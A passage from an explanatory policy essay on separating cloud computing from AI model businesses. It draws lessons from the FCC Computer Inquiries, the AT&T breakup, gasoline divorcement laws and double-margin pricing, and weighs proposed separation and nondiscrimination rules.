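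The second attempt concerned computing. By the 1960s, data-processing firms depended on telephone lines, and telephone companies wanted to enter data processing themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examined this conflict in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. In 1971 it adopted a functional separation called "maximum separation". A telephone company with more than $1 million in annual revenue could process data only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The parent could not give the subsidiary better service or let it use the parent's name. The FCC did not apply the rule to Bell, because it thought the 1956 decree already kept Bell out of data processing.

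The rule soon became hard to apply because some services both carried and processed data. In 1980 the FCC replaced its original distinction with one between "basic" service, which only transmitted information, and "enhanced" services such as email and voicemail. It also limited the separation requirement to AT&T and GTE, another large telephone company. In 1986 the FCC decided that separation had hurt the public too much by reducing efficiency and innovation. It proposed to let telephone companies offer computing directly if they gave competitors equal access to the necessary parts of the network. A federal appeals court twice found that the FCC had explained the change poorly, but in the meantime the agency let the regional telephone companies offer some computing services without a separate subsidiary.

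The last attempt, the breakup of AT&T, began in 1974, when the Justice Department sued the company again, alleging that it had refused to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services to its local network. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local telephone business became seven independent regional companies. The settlement barred them from making telephone equipment and required them to give every long-distance company access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's.

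The breakup of AT&T separated its businesses more clearly than the Computer Inquiries had, because the companies no longer had a common owner. It still needed a great deal of supervision. Judge Harold Greene oversaw the settlement for twelve years and ruled on repeated requests to loosen it, until Congress replaced it with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### Innovation after the breakup

The best evidence that a separation can increase innovation comes from Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). They divided patents into narrow technology groups and treated a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared these groups with others in the same branch of the patent classification, before and after AT&T agreed to the breakup.

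Patenting by American inventors grew 19 percent more in the telecommunications groups than in the comparison groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That amounted to about 1,065 additional patents a year from 1982 to 1990. Firms that had never patented before accounted for 37 percent of the increase. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies, and research spending in the industry rose.

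After the breakup, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, or 24 percent fewer, than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated an intact Bell would have filed. They based the estimate on the combined records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which had followed a similar path before 1982. The successors' number of highly cited patents nevertheless rose. This matters for AI because people feared at the time that a breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor.

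Factors other than separation could explain the overall increase. Free access to Bell's patents probably doesn't explain it, since that access began in 1956. Competition in long distance and equipment was already growing before the breakup, but patenting in the two sets of technologies had followed much the same path from 1970 to 1982. New rules on software patents and computing took effect at about the same time as the settlement, but the increase was still 16 percent when Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents.

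The study cannot separate the effect of the breakup from that of the equal-access rule that came with it. This matters less for Narechania and Sitaraman, who want both, than for anyone who thinks separation alone would be enough. Equal access without a breakup might also have worked nearly as well, though Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the FCC had tried milder remedies for decades. They also found a similar 15 percent rise in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Still, these are only two cases, and both companies were far more dominant than any cloud provider is today.

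### How closely the cloud resembles them

The basic conflict is much the same in cloud computing, where companies compete with customers who depend on them. Cloud companies may also learn more about those customers than a telephone company could. In 1971, data-processing firms told the FCC that telephone companies might pass the firms' business information to affiliated competitors. As Khan recounts, the FCC thought the risk was low because most of the firms would use Bell's lines and Bell could not enter data processing. The leading cloud companies face no such restriction, and the FTC found that at least one of them received this kind of sensitive information.

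But Bell had a stronger reason to exclude competitors. Regulators limited what it could charge for local service, so it could not collect its full monopoly profit there and sought the rest in long distance and equipment. William Baxter, the Justice Department official who insisted on the breakup, believed that regulation created this incentive. Bell could also shift costs from a competitive business to its regulated one, whose customers would pay them through higher rates. Nobody regulates cloud prices, so neither argument applies directly. Both would become relevant if Congress adopted the price regulation that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest might accompany equal-access rules.

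Khan would reserve separation for dominant gatekeepers whose customers have no good substitute, and she thinks regulators should periodically check whether that is still true. Local telephone companies clearly fit this description in 1984, but cloud providers fit it less well because three large ones compete. Separation would also do little to reduce the risk that an outage at one provider takes down many websites at once. Khan attributes that risk to concentration rather than vertical integration, and AWS would be just as large a cloud provider after separation.

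The hardest part of applying these precedents to AI may be defining the basic service. Coal was easy to tell apart from the train that carried it. The FCC had to redraw its line between telephone transmission and data processing within nine years, even though the two had seemed almost as distinct. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the basic cloud service as computational capacity, but cloud companies sell it together with databases and programming tools, and they increasingly build AI into those. Under Ramzanali's bill, a database that used a language model to search its contents could fall on both sides of the bill's dividing line.

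## Objections about efficiency and feasibility, and the replies

A database that uses a language model to search its contents may be more useful than a plain one, so a law that stops cloud companies from selling it could deprive their customers of a better product. Critics of separation expect such losses to be large. Some also doubt that legislators could draw a sensible line between cloud computing and everything else.

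### Designing the parts together

A company that makes chips, runs data centres and trains models can design each to work with the others. Narechania and Sitaraman partly accept this argument. Running a trained model often involves repeating predictable calculations, which engineers can design chips specifically to perform. Training a new model takes far more processing power, and they think even the largest technology companies may keep relying on Nvidia for it.

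High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, an essay written from a software developer's point of view, extends the argument to cloud services. Its main example is Nitro, a combination of hardware and software that AWS built to make its cloud faster and more secure. The author doubts that AWS would have invented Nitro if the law had confined the company to basic services, because it would have had too few products that could use Nitro. *Dark Clouds Ahead*, by the centre-right policy group American Action Forum, predicts that separation would force customers to buy servers, platforms and software from different providers and link them together, which would cost more and be less secure.

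These objections are strongest against a law that leaves cloud companies with little besides bare servers. Ramzanali's bill would let Amazon keep AWS's chips, infrastructure and platform services, so Nitro would still have many uses and customers could still buy servers and platforms together. They would have to buy AI models and finished software elsewhere.

Separation would put at risk the joint design of models and the machines that run them. Separate companies can do some of this by contract. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed, as Ramzanali notes. But in both cases the cloud company had also invested in the developer. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours restraint in antitrust enforcement, argues that such investments can be useful in themselves. When two companies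 spend heavily on technology that only works well together, each could later exploit the other's dependence. A shared stake reduces that risk, and a ban on stakes would remove this protection.

High Scalability calls the recovery of fixed costs the "single greatest weakness" of separation, because a cloud company must build data centres all over the world before it can sell anything, and may stop investing if it can't also earn money from the services that run on them. But the cloud business seems able to pay for itself. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that providers like AWS can earn margins of about 30 percent.

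An integrated company can also pay for AI development with profits from its other businesses, and separation would not necessarily end that. Under Ramzanali's bill, Google could sell its cloud business and keep both Gemini and the search advertising that helps pay for it. Jayapal's framework is stricter because it would also keep AI companies out of search.

Ramzanali goes further and suggests that a breakup could make shareholders richer. He cites business commentators who think that investors undervalue conglomerates and that some customers avoid buying cloud services from a competitor. This is weak evidence, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have split voluntarily but have not.

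### Two markups instead of one

Separation could also raise prices. In the earlier example of a price squeeze, the cloud firm charged rivals $80 for computing power that cost it $50, finishing the service cost another $30, and the cloud firm's own version sold for $100. If the law splits the cloud firm from its model business and the cloud firm still charges $80, the separate model firm must charge at least $110 to cover its costs. If it adds a $10 profit, customers pay $120 instead of $100.

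Economists call this a double margin, because two companies each add a markup. It can also shut out customers who are worth serving. The service costs $80 to provide ($50 + $30), so an integrated firm would gain by selling it to someone willing to pay $95. The separate model firm must also pay the cloud's markup, so it would lose $15 on the same sale.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the integrated firm, because in the example the firm charged $100 to drive out a rival and could have charged $120 afterwards. Independent developers such as Anthropic also already pay the cloud company's markup, so separation would add one only to the models that cloud companies make themselves.

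Competition between clouds would reduce the problem. If another provider offered computing power for $65, the model firm could sell its service for $95. A regulator could also cap the price of computing power. With a cap of $60, the model firm's cost would be $90, and the cloud would still earn $10 per customer towards the cost of its data centres. High Scalability doubts that anyone could set such prices well and predicts rising prices and worsening service, as in other regulated utilities.

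A contract could solve the problem more neatly if the model firm paid the cloud provider a fixed annual fee and then bought computing power at the provider's cost of $50. Serving one more customer would then cost the model firm $80, the same as it costs an integrated firm. But Ramzanali's bill would ban volume discounts, including discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A fixed fee makes computing power cheaper on average for large buyers, so the ban might cover it too. The bill would make it harder to lock customers in, but it could also rule out one of the best ways to avoid a double margin.

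### Refiners and petrol stations

Several American states have tried separation with petrol, whose price is easy to observe. Their "divorcement" laws limit oil refiners' ability to run petrol stations. Maryland passed the first in 1974, and by 1999 six states and the District of Columbia had one.

Vita (1999), in *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control*, compared average monthly petrol prices across states from 1995 to 1997, adjusting for differences such as crude oil prices, wages and population density. He estimated that the laws raised prices by about 2.7 cents a gallon and cost consumers more than $100 million a year. He also cites an earlier study of Maryland, which found that at stations refiners had previously run, self-service prices rose 1.4 cents and full-service prices rose 6.7 cents relative to competitors.

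Economists at the FTC later studied what happened when refiners left retailing voluntarily. Hosken and Taylor (2020), in *Vertical Disintegration*, used prices from individual stations in Florida and New Jersey and estimated that double margins added about 1.2 cents a gallon. Separation may also lower prices, since an integrated refiner may charge competing stations more for their petrol, but their estimate of this effect varied with the stations they chose for comparison.

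In *The Choice of Organizational Form in Gasoline Retailing* (1999), Blass and Carlton studied investment using data from ten refiners that accounted for about half of American retail gasoline sales. The paper grew out of a project for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Between 1984 and 1987, annual investment in new stations rose 153 percent in states without divorcement laws and fell 8 percent in states with them.

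The investment result is fragile. Few states had laws, and their combined investment fell from $21.8 million in 1984 to $7.6 million in 1985 before recovering to $20 million in 1987. Measured from 1985, investment grew 164 percent in those states and 84 percent elsewhere, which reverses the finding. Nevada, one of the states with laws, only passed its law in July 1987.

The price studies are more convincing, and they show that separation can cost consumers money. But double margins were probably worse in petrol retailing than they would be in AI, because many stations sold a single refiner's brand and had to buy from that refiner, whereas an AI developer can at least seek offers from three large cloud providers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, complained in *Restrictions on Vertical Integration (Divorcement)* that having to buy from one refiner raised the prices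 California stations paid by as much as 10 cents a gallon.

The petrol laws also had less harm to prevent. Their supporters wanted to protect dealers from stations run by their own refiner, but Vita points out that a refiner has no reason to ruin efficient dealers who sell its petrol. Consistent with this, Blass and Carlton found that nine refiners handed 646 company-run stations over to dealers between 1986 and 1988. They add that petrol stations are easy to open and have many competitors. Cloud companies have few competitors, and some of their customers sell rival AI models.

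The petrol studies also can't measure innovation, which is the main benefit that Narechania and Sitaraman expect and the one that researchers found after the breakup of AT&T. Still, Vita points out that integration can, in theory, raise the price that independent companies pay for supplies while lowering the price that consumers pay. The same applies to AI, so developers' complaints about higher prices don't prove that the public is worse off.

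### Where the cloud ends

One feasibility objection, made in High Scalability, is that the cloud is "a platform all the way down", with no natural point where basic services stop and added ones begin. Developers used to rent virtual machines, which behave like whole computers, and manage the software on them. They then moved to containers, which are lighter packages of software, and later to "serverless" services, where the provider manages the machines and the developer supplies only the code. The author thinks separation would have stopped this progress at virtual machines.

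Ramzanali's bill avoids most of this problem by leaving infrastructure and platform services together. It takes its definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Containers and serverless computing would normally be permitted, because the customer still runs its own applications.

AI is harder to classify. The bill would let a cloud company use AI to improve its own operations but not offer AI to customers. It defines an AI application as any software that relies even partly on an AI model. A cloud company could probably use machine learning to detect attacks on its servers, but it could not sell the same protection to its customers. As AI becomes part of more ordinary software, the ban would cover more services that people don't usually think of as AI products.

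The bill would give NIST six months to publish a report on the common types of infrastructure and platform services. That would be a large job, since AWS alone lists 356 products. The bill does not require NIST to update the report. Narechania and Sitaraman's claim that separation is easy to administer holds for products such as Gemini and Nova, but much less so for a database or security tool that contains some AI.

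### Stakes, contracts and private data centres

Cloud companies might also keep their influence over AI developers without owning them. ICLE argues that minority investments give cloud companies little influence. Amazon reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic was worth $18.4 billion, and received no board seat. ICLE also thought the developers made no commitments that mattered for competition, either in this deal or in Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection. But FTC staff later found spending commitments and shared revenue data in such partnerships, and these could give a cloud company influence without control.

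Ramzanali's ban on a "beneficial interest" would cover some of these arrangements even when no one holds shares, but the part of its test that asks whether a company has access to competitively sensitive information may be too broad. Any cloud company learns how much computing power its customers use, which a competitor would like to know. Read literally, the bill could stop a cloud company from serving AI developers, which is the opposite of what Ramzanali wants. Congress could fix this by exempting information that a supplier needs to provide its service.

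Exclusive contracts are another possible loophole. According to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), OpenAI could develop its models only on Microsoft's cloud for several years. The separation clause in Ramzanali's bill does not mention such contracts, but the bill's neutrality clause would make them less attractive. It would forbid a cloud company from giving a developer it has invested in or partnered with better prices, better service, or priority when chips are scarce. A developer could still promise to buy from only one cloud, but it could not receive a special discount in return.

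Ramzanali defends his exemption for private data centres by arguing that companies of all sizes run their own computers and that this does not distort the market. His position is reasonable, because a private data centre has no outside customers to mistreat. But the exemption could let Google keep both Gemini and its data centres by closing its cloud to outsiders, which would leave independent developers with one fewer place to rent computing power. Amazon would be unlikely to do the same, given how much AWS earns.

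### Relying on existing law

The American Action Forum would rather rely on existing laws. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, and Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition. It gives Microsoft's software licensing as an example of a practice worth stopping, because some businesses paid up to five times as much to use a Microsoft product on a competitor's cloud. It cites an estimate by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that this cost businesses $1.3 billion a year.

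The example also supports separation. Microsoft gains from such prices because it owns both the software and a cloud, and a software company without a cloud would have little reason to charge them. Existing law may still be able to stop the practice, but Supreme Court decisions on price squeezes and refusals to deal have made similar cases hard to win. The FTC could instead write a general rule under Section 5, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect companies to challenge it in court.

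ICLE warns that intervention could weaken competition, because large technology companies may be the strongest challengers to the leading AI developers. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors and Google's Bard chatbot had 19.5 million, despite all of Google's data. Google has since become a more serious competitor. In 2025, it received 21 percent of spending on access to models, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic and 27 percent for OpenAI, according to an analysis by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite.

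Google, an integrated company, has made the market for models more competitive. Under separation, it could still compete in that market by keeping Gemini and selling its cloud business. But a company that preferred to keep its cloud business would have to sell or close its model business, and a buyer might invest less in it.

### Requiring equal treatment instead

A nondiscrimination rule would preserve the gains from integration while forbidding a cloud company from favouring its own models. Narechania and Sitaraman consider it second best because it is harder to enforce. A regulator would have to audit prices and service or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. They cite the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argued in *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) that rules requiring a company to give others access are not necessarily easier to administer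 than a breakup.

Regulators would still have to monitor prices and service after separation, because Narechania and Sitaraman want equal-access rules to accompany it. But their job would be easier, because a cloud company without its own models has less reason to discriminate, though it might still favour its largest customers.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a nondiscrimination rule for the next layer up, where companies sell access to AI models. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. They based this wording on the Communications Act of 1934, which regulated telephone companies. A model company could still offer tiers of service at different prices, and it could refuse customers for security reasons or because of sanctions. It could not use confidential information about a customer's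 application to build a competing one.

The rule would cover applications that the model company has invested in as well as those it owns. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models in its AI tools for lawyers. OpenAI would have to offer competing legal tools the same terms it gives Harvey.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to its other customers, and the draft does not define that phrase. A regulator or court would have to decide such disputes one at a time, perhaps after the customer had lost its users.

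In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali and former FCC chair Tom Wheeler defend the same approach. They write that model companies building applications "is not the problem" and object only when those companies use their control of the models to hold competitors back. They also report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, which bans self-preferencing by large platforms, to generative AI services.

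Ramzanali therefore supports separation for the cloud but only equal treatment for models, much as Narechania and Sitaraman do. It is not obvious why the two layers need different rules. If discrimination is too hard to detect in the cloud, it may also be too hard to detect in models, and Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a model company could quietly slow down a competitor's service. One possible reason for different rules is that application developers can compare the speed, price and version of the model they receive, while a cloud customer waiting for scarce chips can't easily find out who got them first.
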